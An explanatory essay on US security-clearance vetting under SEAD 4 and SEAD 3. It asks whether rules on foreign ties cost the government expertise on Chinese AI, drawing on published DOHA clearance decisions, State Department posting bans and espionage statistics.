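# Security vetting and expertise on rival AI ecosystems

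## What security vetting checks and what an expert on a rival's AI has to know

Security vetting is how a government judges whether it can trust a person with its secrets. It includes an investigation, a decision and later monitoring. A person who passes receives a security clearance, a decision that she may see classified information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Vetting is part of counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying. Officials closely examine foreign ties because a foreign intelligence service can use a friend or a parent to reach someone who holds secrets. But people also learn about a foreign country by living there and making friends. This is a problem for a government that wants area experts, people who know a country's language, institutions and people through long study and usually residence.

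Governments now want experts on their rivals' artificial intelligence (AI) ecosystems: the laboratories, researchers, chips, data centres, funders, regulators and users, and the links among them. Many governments vet people, and Britain calls its most thorough common check Developed Vetting. The United States publishes its judges' reasoning in many contested cases, so most of the public evidence is American and mostly concerns China as the rival.

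Suppose an American applies to a defence contractor for a job analysing Chinese AI, and the job requires a Top Secret clearance. She did a master's degree in Beijing, speaks good Chinese and still swaps messages every week or so with classmates who now work at Chinese AI laboratories.

### The application

She begins with a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, which has sections on foreign contacts, foreign business and foreign travel. An honest applicant therefore supplies much of the information the government may later hold against her. She cannot leave the classmates off, because deliberate omission is itself a ground for refusal under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which sets the criteria for US clearances. Refusing to answer an investigator's lawful questions will also normally lead to denial. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access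 to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints the directive in full.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then investigates. Its director, David Cattler, told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that the agency does vetting for 95 percent of the federal government and had carried out 2.7 million investigations and 668,000 adjudications, or decisions, in the previous year (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0*, 2026). At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, recalled a backlog of as many as 750,000 cases from a time when a Top Secret clearance took about two years on average. By 2024 the backlog had fallen to about 200,000. DCSA has since turned to AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes software that makes many small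 decisions and passes them up to a human.

Slow vetting keeps out qualified people who cannot wait a year or longer, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *Transforming Security Clearance Policy*, a set of notes on clearances and secrecy. A Chinese-speaking AI specialist with other job offers is an obvious example.

An official called an adjudicator decides the application and can approve it, approve it with a warning, or approve it with an exception where safeguards can manage a specific risk. If the adjudicator doesn't approve it, DCSA sends a statement of reasons, which the applicant can answer and contest before an administrative judge. This process can take more than eighteen months. In one Defense Department case, *ISCR Case No. 25-01093* (Harvey, 2026), a mechanical engineer with parents in China applied on December 14, 2024, received his statement of reasons the following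 October, had his hearing in May 2026 and lost on July 2.

### What counts as foreign influence

SEAD 4 covers contractors, consultants and grantees as well as officials, though not the President, members of Congress or federal judges whom the President appoints. It has thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, on matters such as allegiance, debt, alcohol and drugs. Guideline B, on foreign influence, should worry the applicant most. Under it, foreign contacts are a concern if they divide a person's allegiance or leave the person open to manipulation, pressure or coercion. The adjudicator must consider which country the contacts live in, including whether it has a record of targeting Americans for classified or sensitive information.

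Nine conditions can disqualify an applicant. The first, which fits the expert almost exactly, is contact by any method with a foreign relative, friend or professional associate, if the contact creates a heightened risk of exploitation, pressure or coercion. Another applies where a person's duty to protect information or technology might conflict with a wish to help a foreign friend by sharing it. A third concerns conduct while living abroad that could expose the person to pressure. The rest cover matters such as foreign property, shared living quarters, unreported ties and dealings with foreign intelligence officers.

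Six conditions can mitigate the concern, and it is worth going through how she stands on each.

- The relationships, the country or the friends' positions make it unlikely that she will ever have to choose between them and the United States. China counts against her, and so does the friends' line of work.
- Her sense of obligation to the foreigners is minimal, or her ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that she would settle any conflict in its favour. This is her best hope.
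- The contact is so casual and infrequent that it carries little risk. Weekly messages will not pass: Harvey cites a ruling that contact every two or three months is frequent.
- The contacts are on US government business, or an agency head has approved them. She was a student, with no agency to approve anything.
- She has promptly followed her agency's rules on reporting contacts. A newcomer has had no such rules to follow.
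- Her foreign business or property is too small or routine to give anyone a hold on her. She has none.

The third condition is awkward for an expert, because she would learn least about a Chinese laboratory from contacts casual and rare enough to be harmless.

SEAD 4's list of definitions omits the important phrase "heightened risk", so the phrase's meaning comes from decided cases. Harvey describes it as a risk greater than the normal one of having a relative under a foreign government. Harvey adds that close ties abroad do not disqualify anyone as a matter of law, but a single such tie can be enough to raise the concern. The country involved matters a great deal. A country can count as hostile without any fighting if its policies consistently threaten US national security, and an applicant with relatives there carries a "very heavy burden" of persuasion.

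The official findings about China that would make Washington want to hire an AI analyst also count against her friendships in a clearance case. In the engineer's case, the government's lawyer submitted a summary of such findings, which Harvey reproduced. According to the summary, China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and it gathers technology by means that include talent recruitment and international collaboration.

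SEAD 4 tilts the decision further against the applicant by requiring that "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security." The government needs only substantial evidence of a disqualifying condition, which Harvey, following the courts, puts at more than a scintilla and less than a preponderance. The burden then shifts to the applicant. A refusal is not a finding of disloyalty. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), appeal judges took away a man's clearance because of his wife's family in China, while writing that his conduct and character were not at issue.

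SEAD 4 gives applicants some protection. Adjudicators may not discriminate by national origin, dual citizenship does not disqualify by itself, and they must weigh the "whole person" using nine factors, including the seriousness of the conduct, its recency, the motive and the potential for pressure. The government's need for the applicant's knowledge is not one of the nine factors. It can count only through a waiver, an exception for cases where the benefit of clearing someone clearly outweighs the concern. Some people with foreign ties are still cleared. In June 2026, Hale (2026) found in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* that an applicant had mitigated concerns about foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities.

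### After the clearance

If the expert gets a clearance, her continuing duties come from a companion directive, SEAD 3, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) summarises in *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*. Before a private trip abroad, she must submit an itinerary and obtain approval, and she must report any departure from it within five business days of her return. She must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. She must also report continuing associations with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any contact with them, online or in person, that involves exchanging personal information. After reporting a friend, she needs to update the report only when the relationship changes significantly.

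Top Secret holders must report more, including foreign bank accounts, foreign property, voting in foreign elections, foreign roommates and marriage. Everyone with a clearance must also report certain behaviour by colleagues, such as unexplained wealth or an unwillingness to follow security rules.

She can keep her friends, but she has to report each friendship and get permission for each visit to Beijing. Agency heads may also prohibit some things outright. ODNI lets agencies relax the rules a little by keeping lists of pre-approved countries, though China seems very unlikely to be on one. The rules also create considerable paperwork. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* puts the number of cleared contractor employees at over a million, across 12,000 facilities, and acknowledges that filing all their trips one by one is difficult.

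The government used to reinvestigate cleared people about every five years. Under continuous vetting, automated searches of police, financial and other records now run all the time and raise an alert when something turns up. DCSA had more than 3.8 million people under continuous vetting by the 2024 hearing, where defense officials testified that it catches worrying behaviour much sooner than the old reviews did. That is plausible for arrests and debts, but database searches are less useful for judging the motives of a contact such as an old classmate.

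The two directives have been stable. Harvey was still applying the June 2017 text of SEAD 4 in July 2026, and the NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, the nuclear regulator's guidance for its own staff and contractors, treats SEAD 3 as in force. The recent changes are in how officials apply the rules. As Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard ordered agencies to study random polygraph tests and to ask employees and applicants about leaks to the press, according to CBS News' *DNI Tulsi Gabbard orders U.S. intel agency leaders to stem leaks*. Jamison (2026), in *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*, reported in July that Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, was pressing ODNI to act on its priority recommendations about vetting. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported that by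 September contractors were complaining about how DCSA manages continuous vetting alerts and wanted figures.

### What the job takes

Assessing a rival's AI takes several kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. A good engineer who doesn't know Chinese would lack some of it, as would a good linguist who doesn't know engineering.

One kind of knowledge the expert needs is technical. An analyst has to read a laboratory's paper and judge whether the computing power it reports could have produced the model it describes, or test the model on new problems to see whether its published scores are accurate. The US government is working on this technical knowledge. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reported in 2026 on a presidential directive that orders work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government, and on a curriculum to teach security staff about AI's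 capabilities, limitations and uses.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may be talking about systems that escape human control, about censorship and foreign hackers, or about all of these. An English translator has to choose one word, but a reader who knows the official's other speeches can often tell what the official means.

An expert also has to know who has influence. If two professors sign the same open letter about AI risk, the expert needs to know that only one of them briefs ministers. The expert also has to know whether a regulator that publishes a draft rule usually gets its way. Living in the country helps, as do years of reading.

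Informal contact is the last of these and the hardest to replace. Friends inside a field know which results their colleagues believe, which rules everyone ignores, and whether a celebrated project is in trouble. They can pass this on without betraying a confidence, since most of it is ordinary professional gossip.

Open sources, meaning information that anyone may lawfully obtain, cover much of what an expert has to know. Laboratories publish papers and sometimes the weights of their models (the numbers that make up a trained system), which anyone with enough computing power can download and test. Company filings, procurement notices, job advertisements, draft regulations and speeches are also useful, at least to someone who reads Chinese and knows where to look. On technical questions about released models, an uncleared analyst may be as well informed as a cleared one. Open sources are weak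 on models that a laboratory has not released, chips that a company has reason to hide, and opinions that people do not publish. Secret intelligence may reveal some of this, and informal contact some of the rest. A clearance would give the applicant access to the secret reports, but it would also put her friendships with informal contacts under supervision.

### The argument and the two errors

People who think vetting costs too much expertise are, with variations, making an argument with four premises:

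1. Good assessment of a rival's AI needs area experts.
2. Area expertise comes from foreign ties: residence, friendships, sometimes family.
3. Vetting penalises those ties.
4. The resulting loss of expertise leads to costly misjudgement of the rival.

All four premises have to hold, and each could fail separately. The first is weak if open sources and technical skill are enough. The second is weak if people can learn what they need from libraries, from Taiwan or from Chinese researchers who have moved abroad. The text of Guideline B supports the third, but a strictly worded rule can still lead to few refusals. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because governments misjudge rivals for many reasons, including wanting to hear a particular answer, and more experts might not have helped.

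Even if all four are true, it would not follow that the rules should be looser, because vetting exists to prevent betrayal. Vetting can fail through wrongful exclusion, which keeps out a loyal person whose knowledge the government needed, or through wrongful admission, which gives access to someone who later betrays it. Kyzer (2026), in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring*, warns that foreign adversaries work through résumés, recruiters and professional relationships, which are also how experts find jobs and colleagues.

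Let *p* be the chance that the applicant would betray her access, *L* the harm if she did, and *V* the value that the government loses by keeping her out. Admitting her is worth it when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pL*, or when *p* is less than *V*/(*V* + *L*). If a betrayal would do a thousand times as much harm as her loyal work would do good, the threshold is about one in a thousand, and a very strict rule looks sensible. If her work might prevent a serious mistake about China, *V* and the threshold rise. If she could do nearly the same work outside government from open sources, they fall. The rule on doubt accounts for *L* but, apart from waivers, not for *V*.

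With a fixed amount of information about applicants, vetters can reject fewer trustworthy people only by clearing more risky ones, and vice versa. Better information can reduce both errors. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) express roughly this hope in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, arguing that risk-based vetting would let American AI laboratories keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. They write about company staff, but the same reasoning applies to government analysts.

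### Three ways to lose an expert

Discussions of the "cost of vetting" often run together three things that have different causes.

Clearance denials seem to be rare. On the blog of the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, Ashley Jones cites Pentagon figures for fiscal 2021 of 836,461 cases closed and 1,810 denied or revoked, or about one in 460. The total covers applicants with every sort of history, so it doesn't show how often people with friends in Beijing are denied. Good public figures are also scarce. The Federation of American Scientists noted that ODNI at first redacted the percentage of denials and revocations in its report for fiscal 2019.

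Some people exclude themselves before they apply, which leaves no record. The applicant might have turned down the place in Beijing because someone told her it would ruin her chances, or taken a job at a bank, or lost touch with the classmates. The same pressure can affect an applicant's family. In the 2026 appeal involving a wife's family, the applicant's wife had cut her video calls to her parents from every week or two to about once a month, for fear that her husband would lose his job. The appeal judges gave the couple little credit for this because she had done it for the clearance. A low denial rate is not evidence against this kind of loss, and could even result from it if the people most likely to be denied never apply.

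Secrecy limits what people can learn and discuss even after they pass vetting. Clearance makes a person eligible for classified information, but whether she needs to know a particular secret is a separate decision, and the government keeps some of its most sensitive material in compartments with their own access lists. According to the Federation of American Scientists, only about two-thirds of the 4.2 million people with clearances in fiscal 2019 had access to classified information. Talking to outsiders is harder still, because ODNI's definition of unauthorised disclosure includes confirming or acknowledging classified information as well as handing it over. If a university scholar of Chinese AI correctly guesses what is in a secret report, a cleared analyst cannot confirm it. If the scholar is wrong, the analyst may hesitate to ask the question that would show why. Relaxing Guideline B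 would not remove these limits.

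## Published clearance decisions and bans on postings

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), the Pentagon body that hears contested clearance cases from defence contractors' staff, publishes its judges' decisions without the applicants' names. Outsiders can use these decisions to partly check the common belief that a degree from a Chinese university, or a few Chinese friends, disqualifies a person from holding a clearance.

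One administrative judge decides each case, after a hearing or, if the applicant prefers, on paper. Either side can then appeal to a three-member Appeal Board, so an applicant who wins before the judge may lose on appeal. The board looks for errors of fact or law without hearing the evidence again. If it finds a serious error, it can send the case back to the judge or, where it thinks the right result is clear, reverse the decision itself. Judges at both levels often quote the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which held that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials."

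### A professor and an engineer

In July 2023 a professor of semiconductor technology at a leading American university applied for his first clearance. He came from Spain, had been an American citizen since 2014 and held one of the government's highest awards for young scientists. Since about 2012 he had co-owned an American company with a former doctoral student who was a Chinese national, and in 2025, with his application still pending, he started a second company with another. He had been to China two or three times for conferences, most recently in 2019, and sat on several Spanish advisory boards. Officials took two years to send him a statement of reasons, and Hale cleared him in June 2026.

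Hale accepted that the companies raised a concern, since China has an authoritarian government and spies on the United States. He found no heightened risk in the Spanish ties, because the government had offered no evidence about Spain. Hale then considered how much of each tie remained. The first student had quit the first company in January 2025, keeping about 2 percent of it. The second student had pushed the professor out of his leading role and cut his stake from 30 percent to 5 percent. The professor had resigned from two of the Spanish boards on April 1, 2026, the day before the record closed. Hale weighed these weakened ties against the professor's American doctorate, career, home and family. He also counted in the professor's favor that he had told his university and the government about his business interests.

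Hale read the evidence generously, writing that the professor had cut off all contact with his former students although he had eaten lunch with one of them in December 2025, three months before the hearing. Hale also accepted that a scientist of this standing will always have foreign contacts. Because the professor had no family in China, Hale distinguished his case from one in which a foreign government could put pressure on an applicant's relatives.

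Less than three weeks later Harvey refused clearance to the mechanical engineer with parents in China. The case shows how heavily a parent there can count against an applicant. The engineer had two degrees from China and a doctorate from an American university. He, his wife and his three daughters were American citizens, and his supervisor called him one of the company's top employees. His mother had retired from the front desk of a local hospital, and his father, a former clerk in a government agency, was in poor health after a stroke. He spoke to them once or twice a week, mostly about health and food.

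Harvey reasoned that the law presumes people care about their parents, and that the engineer's weekly calls with his supported this. China's intelligence gathering heightened the risk. If the parents received a pension or other state benefits, officials could cut these off to put pressure on their son. The engineer's American ties were strong but did not outweigh the risk. Harvey gave him a little credit because the calls were about health and food, but did not treat contact with a parent as casual. Chinese officials might never have heard of the couple, but this made no difference because the Appeal Board has held that a relative's obscurity is not a useful measure of risk. Nobody alleged that the engineer would choose to help China.

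The government had not listed his Chinese degrees, his four family visits since 2018, or the apartment he expected to inherit, worth perhaps $100,000 to $150,000, as concerns. It did list his wife's parents, retired farmers who had recently moved to the United States, but Harvey decided that point in his favour.

### Taiwan, Hong Kong and Israel

Having relatives in a friendly place can also lead to the denial of a clearance if China threatens that place. *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (Cefola, 2025) concerned a young American-born man who had grown up in Taiwan, returned to the United States for college in 2018 and then gone to work for a defence contractor. His father had worked for an electronics company and his mother had always been a housewife. Cefola cleared him in December 2025, explaining in a few sentences that his parents had no link to Taiwan's government, that his contact with them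 was casual and infrequent, and that as a native-born American he could be expected to put the United States first.

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' Appeal Board reversed the decision ten weeks later, in *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026). The Board objected that Cefola had barely explained his decision and had ignored what China's threat to Taiwan meant for the applicant's parents, who lived there. It also held that the applicant's weekly calls to his mother were not infrequent. It found that he lacked "deep and longstanding" American ties, noting that he had few assets in either country, though he was in his mid-twenties and unlikely to have many. He had about $660 in his employer's savings plan. The Board also counted against him his four months of military service in Taiwan in 2023, which Taiwan requires of all its adult male citizens.

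Applicants with ties to Taiwan had won in earlier years. Rivera (2018), in *ISCR Case No. 16-04086*, cleared an immigrant who had renounced his Taiwanese citizenship and had substantial property in the United States, partly because of relations between the two governments. Matchinski (2017), in *ISCR Case No. 15-08029*, cleared a research scientist who had two brothers in Taiwan and occasional, cordial contact with a former mentor, a senior scientist for Taiwan's government. She had previously held a clearance while working for the US military. These cases and the one in 2026 don't establish that decisions have become stricter, because both earlier applicants had more of an American record and three cases are too few to show a trend.

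The board has held that judges must assess relatives in Hong Kong as they would relatives in China, because of Beijing's actions there since 2019, including the national security law of 2020. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-00750* (2025) concerned a man who had served eight years in the US reserve forces. His parents lived in Hong Kong, and he had a share worth about $350,000 in his grandparents' home there. Cefola had cleared him too, after warning the government's lawyer at the hearing not to count on him "writing a whole lot about China." The board reversed that decision as well. The parents had a form of British nationality that might let them move to Britain, but the board dismissed this as speculation.

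In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02063* (2026), the applicant's sister lived in Israel and had served in its army, spending about the last six months of her service in an intelligence division. Cefola was again the judge, and his reasoning was just as thin. The board criticised him for much the same failings as in the Taiwan case, but this time it sent the case back for him to explain his reasoning properly. The board does this when it sees a significant chance of a different result, whereas in the Taiwan case it had concluded that denial was the clear outcome. The facts also differ, since the relative here was a sister rather than a parent and the applicant had deeper American roots. Still, the two decisions suggest that the country involved can settle a case that the applicant's own circumstances leave open.

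### Which ties did the work

None of the judges relied on study in China when refusing clearance. Harvey mentions the engineer's two degrees only as biography. Coacher (2022), in *ISCR Case No. 19-03497*, considered another engineer who had gone to high school and college in China. The government had listed seven of her friends as a concern, but its lawyer acknowledged that her parents were the real issue. Coacher found for her on the friends, with whom she had lost touch, but she lost the case. Her mother had been a doctor with a rank equivalent to colonel in China's army and still worked at one of its hospitals, and her father worked for a state-owned airline.

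Academic ties to a foreign government do not always prevent clearance. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-00134* (2024) involved a researcher who had held fellowships at a foreign agency during his master's and doctorate, and who still had slight contact with his adviser there. The judge cleared him in a two-page summary decision, and the government's lawyer didn't object. The decision doesn't name the country, so it is weaker evidence about China.

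Foreman (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, dealt with an Iraqi-born American who had moved back to Baghdad and wanted to work as a linguist for a US contractor. The government argued that his residence in Iraq showed a preference for a foreign country. Foreman rejected this, writing that merely living in a country, even a hostile one, triggers none of the conditions in the guideline on foreign preference. The man still lost the case, and with it the job, because his parents, brother, sister and in-laws were all in Iraq. Of all these applicants, he comes closest to the area expert that governments want.

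Friends can count against an applicant, however. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00460*, Cefola (2026) refused clearance to a consultant from Taiwan who was in touch with at least 55 people with roots there or in China. Thirty of them still lived in Taiwan, and some of the 55 worked in software and data science. The consultant described all of them as casual and infrequent contacts, gave no details and did not reply to the government's written case. Cefola wrote that one or more of these contacts could conceivably have been excused. The consultant's father, a retired lieutenant colonel in Taiwan's air force, counted against him separately.

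That is the closest published case to that of the applicant in the previous section, who swaps messages with classmates at Chinese AI laboratories. It doesn't settle what would happen to her. Her list of friends is presumably shorter, and she could describe each friendship in detail, which the consultant did not try to do. But her friends live in China and work in a field that China's government has made a priority, whereas the professor's Chinese partners were running companies in the United States. In these decisions, friends in China make a case harder, but none shows a well-prepared applicant losing because of friends alone.

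Property and money mattered less than the guideline's text might suggest. Judges mostly treated them as signs of how close a family was. In Coacher's case, the parents had given their daughter at least $50,000 towards a house, which Coacher cited as evidence of closeness. American assets helped the professor, but about $400,000 in such assets was not enough for the man whose wife has family in China, whose appeal is described in the previous section.

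The presumption of family affection also covered that man's in-laws. The appeal judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals presumed that he shared his wife's attachment to them, although he speaks no Chinese and had little to do with them. They criticised the original judge for ignoring her two cousins in China, who had grown up with her like sisters. She talked to one of them every week.

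The judges gave little credit for her reduced calls to her parents, while Hale gave the professor full credit for leaving boards a day before the record closed. The difference makes some sense, because a person can end a business relationship by resigning but can't end a family relationship by phoning less often. It also means that the applicants with the most to lose have the fewest ways to address the concern, short of moving their parents to the United States.

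Failure to report foreign contacts mattered in a Russian case, *ISCR Case No. 25-00370*, in which Harvey (2026) refused a man clearance on grounds of both foreign influence and personal conduct. The man had left Russia at the age of five and had contact with his father, uncle and grandmother there once or twice a year, but he had answered no to the form's question about close or continuing foreign contacts. Failure to report did not decide any of the Chinese, Taiwanese or Hong Kong cases above, and the government did not accuse any of those applicants of hiding a relative.

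The man's lawyer was a former judge at the Department of Energy, which applies the same guidelines, and she submitted one of her old rulings. She had held that foreign relatives and foreign travel do not raise a concern by themselves, and that the government must explain how they heighten the risk. Harvey, who was not bound by the ruling, admitted it as evidence but held that the Pentagon's statements of reasons need no such explanation. The same relatives might therefore be a weaker ground for refusal in one department than in another.

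These cases suggest that vetting penalises close relatives in China much more than knowledge of China. If so, the common belief about study and friends is mostly wrong, and the third premise of the argument in the previous section needs narrowing. An American with no Chinese family who spent five years in Beijing probably has a better chance of clearance than a Chinese-born engineer who has no professional contacts in China but phones his mother there every Sunday. Phoning a parent doesn't give anyone expertise on Chinese AI. But people with parents in China often speak the language perfectly and know the country's institutions firsthand, so a rule about parents still shuts out a good part of the available expertise.

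### What the published cases leave out

There seems to be no public count of outcomes under the foreign influence guideline, and the Pentagon's total for fiscal 2021 doesn't separate denials by grounds. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *2026 DOHA Appeal Board Decisions* (2026), the official index for the year, lists files only by case number, so counting the China cases would require opening each one.

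Even a full count of published decisions would cover an unusual group of applicants. Adjudicators clear most people without a hearing, and no reasoning is published for those approvals, including any for people with Chinese friends or relatives. An applicant who takes another job while waiting may never get a decision. One software engineer, whose case Jones describes, waited 266 days between her statement of reasons and her refusal, 43 of them during a government shutdown. The appeals above are even less typical, because in each one the government chose to challenge a decision to grant clearance. Some contested cases are also strange, such as one in which the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals considered a man whom the government accused of believing that his Chinese wife was a spy.

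The largest gap in the published decisions is at the agencies that most want experts on China. The CIA and the National Security Agency make their own clearance decisions and don't publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether they are stricter than the Pentagon's judges or more willing to take a risk on someone they need. Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel hears its cases in private too. Published decisions also leave out people who never applied.

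### Diplomats barred from the countries they knew

A count of refusals would also miss people who passed vetting but could not use what they knew. For years the State Department cleared some diplomats but barred them from serving in particular countries, under what it called assignment restrictions.

Thomas Wong is the best-known example. According to The Japan Times, he grew up in a Chinese-speaking household, studied in China, graduated from the military academy at West Point and served with the Army in the Balkans. He joined the foreign service because he thought he could do the most good in China, but officers of Diplomatic Security, the department's security branch, told him that he could not work there. In their letter, they cited a potential for undue "foreign preference" and suggested that he might be vulnerable to "foreign influence", reasons that Wong considered vague and wrong.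 He fought the decision for years and took up a post at the embassy in Beijing more than a decade after joining.

There is a reasonable case for banning some postings. A ban is milder than refusing a clearance, and Chinese intelligence can reach an officer living in Beijing more easily than one in Brussels. If the worry is that the Chinese police might pressure a diplomat's cousin, keeping the diplomat out of China gives them fewer opportunities to use that pressure.

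But these bans give only partial protection, because diplomats posted elsewhere can still see sensitive cables, still have cousins, and can still be approached by a foreign intelligence service. The bans also keep officers from working where their knowledge is most useful. The State Department was willing to trust Wong with secrets everywhere except in the country whose language he had spoken since childhood. The practice was not limited to China. Andy Kim, now a senator from New Jersey, has described getting a letter when he was at the department that barred him from working on Korea, although he had not asked to.

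The process gave diplomats less protection than contractors had. A contractor whom the Pentagon turns down gets a statement of reasons, a hearing and a published decision, while a restricted diplomat got only a letter. Congress ordered the State Department in 2016 to create a way to appeal, and in 2021 it required that restricted employees have the same appeal rights as people who lose a clearance. In 2023 the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, announced that the department would stop imposing the restrictions. A later secretary could undo that policy change, but the right to appeal is in law. Because the department does not publish individual decisions, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change has brought more Chinese-speaking officers to Beijing.

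## Records of Americans who spied

Foreign intelligence services have used relatives, friends and lovers to recruit Americans, and enough cases have become public for researchers to count them. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has the main collection of cases. The Pentagon founded the center in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for about 17 years.

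PERSEREC's fourth report on the subject, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 Americans who began spying, or trying to spy, between 1947 and 2015. Several coders used a detailed codebook to turn newspapers, biographies, court papers and earlier case histories into data. Most people were included because they had been convicted. Others were included because there was clear evidence that they had spied, although they had defected, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense. Herbig also included people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign government if there was evidence that they had gathered information for it.

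These records leave out spies who haven't been caught and those the government dealt with quietly. The definition of spying has also widened over time. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, Herbig puts 52 under "classic" espionage, which includes several people who leaked secrets to the press. The other 15 were foreign agents or had broken export laws.

### What the security side can point to

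Herbig sorts the 209 by when they began.

| | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Had foreign relatives | 36 (53%) | 18 (24%) | 31 (46%) |
| Had foreign connections | 12 (18%) | 14 (19%) | 39 (58%) |
| Had foreign cultural ties | 6 (9%) | 11 (15%) | 34 (51%) |
| Held no clearance on starting | 12 (18%) | 21 (28%) | 29 (43%) |
| Money the only or main motive | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
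| Divided loyalties the only or main motive | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |

"Connections" means business or professional relationships and acquaintances. "Cultural ties" include speaking the language of origin at home or belonging to groups concerned with the country of origin. One person can have all three kinds of tie. The true shares may be higher, because the coders combined "no" and "unknown".

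The 1980s group differs from the others because it contains many young servicemen who tried to sell something to the Soviets and were quickly caught. Spies who began after 1989 were older and better educated, and more than half had foreign connections. The destinations for their information also changed, and China became the most common, with 15 attempts or deliveries, ahead of Russia with nine and Cuba with seven.

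Loyalty is a fair starting point for a defence of strict vetting. Herbig defines divided loyalties as a commitment to another country or cause that a person puts ahead of the United States. Of the 23 recent spies who were naturalised citizens, 17 had divided loyalties among their motives, compared with 13 of the 44 who were native-born.

*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier PERSEREC study of 150 spies, found that foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of the spies who had foreign attachments, against 6 percent of those who had none. All but one of the recruited spies passed information, whereas the FBI caught many volunteers in stings before they could pass any. Of the spies who passed information, 53 percent had foreign attachments, compared with 18 percent of those intercepted first.

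Finally, a single spy can do enormous damage. Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant in West Germany, ran a ring that sold NATO's plans for defending Europe. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who trained recruits, gave Russia the names and assignments of all the trainees he had worked with. The official might say that preventing one such case would justify keeping out some people with relatives in Beijing.

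That is a serious argument, though some of the figures are easy to misread. According to the summary of Herbig's report, money was a motive for 28 percent of the recent group and divided loyalties for 22 percent. But these are shares of the 134 motives the coders recorded, and many people had several. Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people (55 percent), and divided loyalties for 30 (45 percent). On the table's narrower measure, which counts only the sole or main motive, the two are almost level at 37 and 35 percent.

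Herbig also cautions that part of the rise in divided loyalties comes from the wider definition of espionage, since people who work as unregistered agents of their home country are likely to feel some loyalty to it. Travel and the internet have also made foreign ties easier to keep up, and more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. Foreign connections rose among spies born in the United States too, and 19 of those in the recent group had them.

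The figures on coercion are relevant to the mechanical engineer who lost his case because officials might threaten his parents' pension. Coercion was the main motive for five people in the earliest group and for nobody who began after 1979. The KGB coerced one of the last, Svetlana Tumanova, by threatening her family in the Soviet Union. Herbig attributes the decline to the end of the Iron Curtain, which had trapped relatives in Eastern Europe, and to the growing acceptance of homosexuality, which made blackmail harder. A vetting official could reply that the count is low because vetting keeps out the people who would be easiest to coerce. That may be right, but it makes the rule difficult to test, because the count would also be low if such threats were rare.

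### The Cato count

The other large count comes from Alex Nowrasteh, who directs immigration studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and is sceptical of broad restrictions. His *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021) lists 1,485 identified spies who operated on American soil from 1990 to 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born.

Nowrasteh's count of 1,485 spies includes 815 people who broke arms export laws, whom most people would not call spies. Of these, 281 had supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels. Without the arms cases there are 670 spies, of whom 121 were born in China.

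Unlike PERSEREC, Nowrasteh calculated rates per person. Excluding the arms cases, a Chinese-born person in the United States had about a 1 in 614,000 chance each year of being identified as a spy, about 42 times the chance for a native-born American (1 in 25.8 million).

Some of that gap reflects where the government looked. From 2018 the Justice Department ran a programme aimed at Chinese espionage, and Nowrasteh notes that prosecutors may overlook spies from friendly countries. The list also includes people who stole company secrets and people still awaiting trial. These factors are unlikely to explain a 42-fold gap. But the rate is still very low. Among a thousand Chinese-born people living in the United States for thirty years, one would expect about 0.05 identified spies.

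Ancestry is a much poorer guide than birthplace to who spies. Only five people on the list, even counting arms cases, were US-born Americans of Chinese descent, slightly fewer than their share of the population would predict. Of the 276 people whose activities benefited China, 99 were not ethnically Chinese, and 58 of those were white Americans born in the United States.

Nowrasteh concluded that the danger justified excluding likely spies under existing law, but not a ban on travel and immigration from China. The rates describe residents and visitors, most of whom never have access to secrets, so they don't show how often a Chinese-born engineer with a clearance spies.

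### The comparison nobody has published

Measuring how well foreign ties predict spying requires the share of spies who have such ties and the share of loyal people with clearances who have them. PERSEREC gives the first share, but neither PERSEREC nor Nowrasteh gives the second.

The second number makes a great difference. In Herbig's recent group, 39 people had foreign connections and 28 had none on record. Let *f* be the share of loyal cleared people who have connections. The odds of spying for someone with connections, compared with someone without, are then

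(39 ÷ 28) ÷ (*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)).

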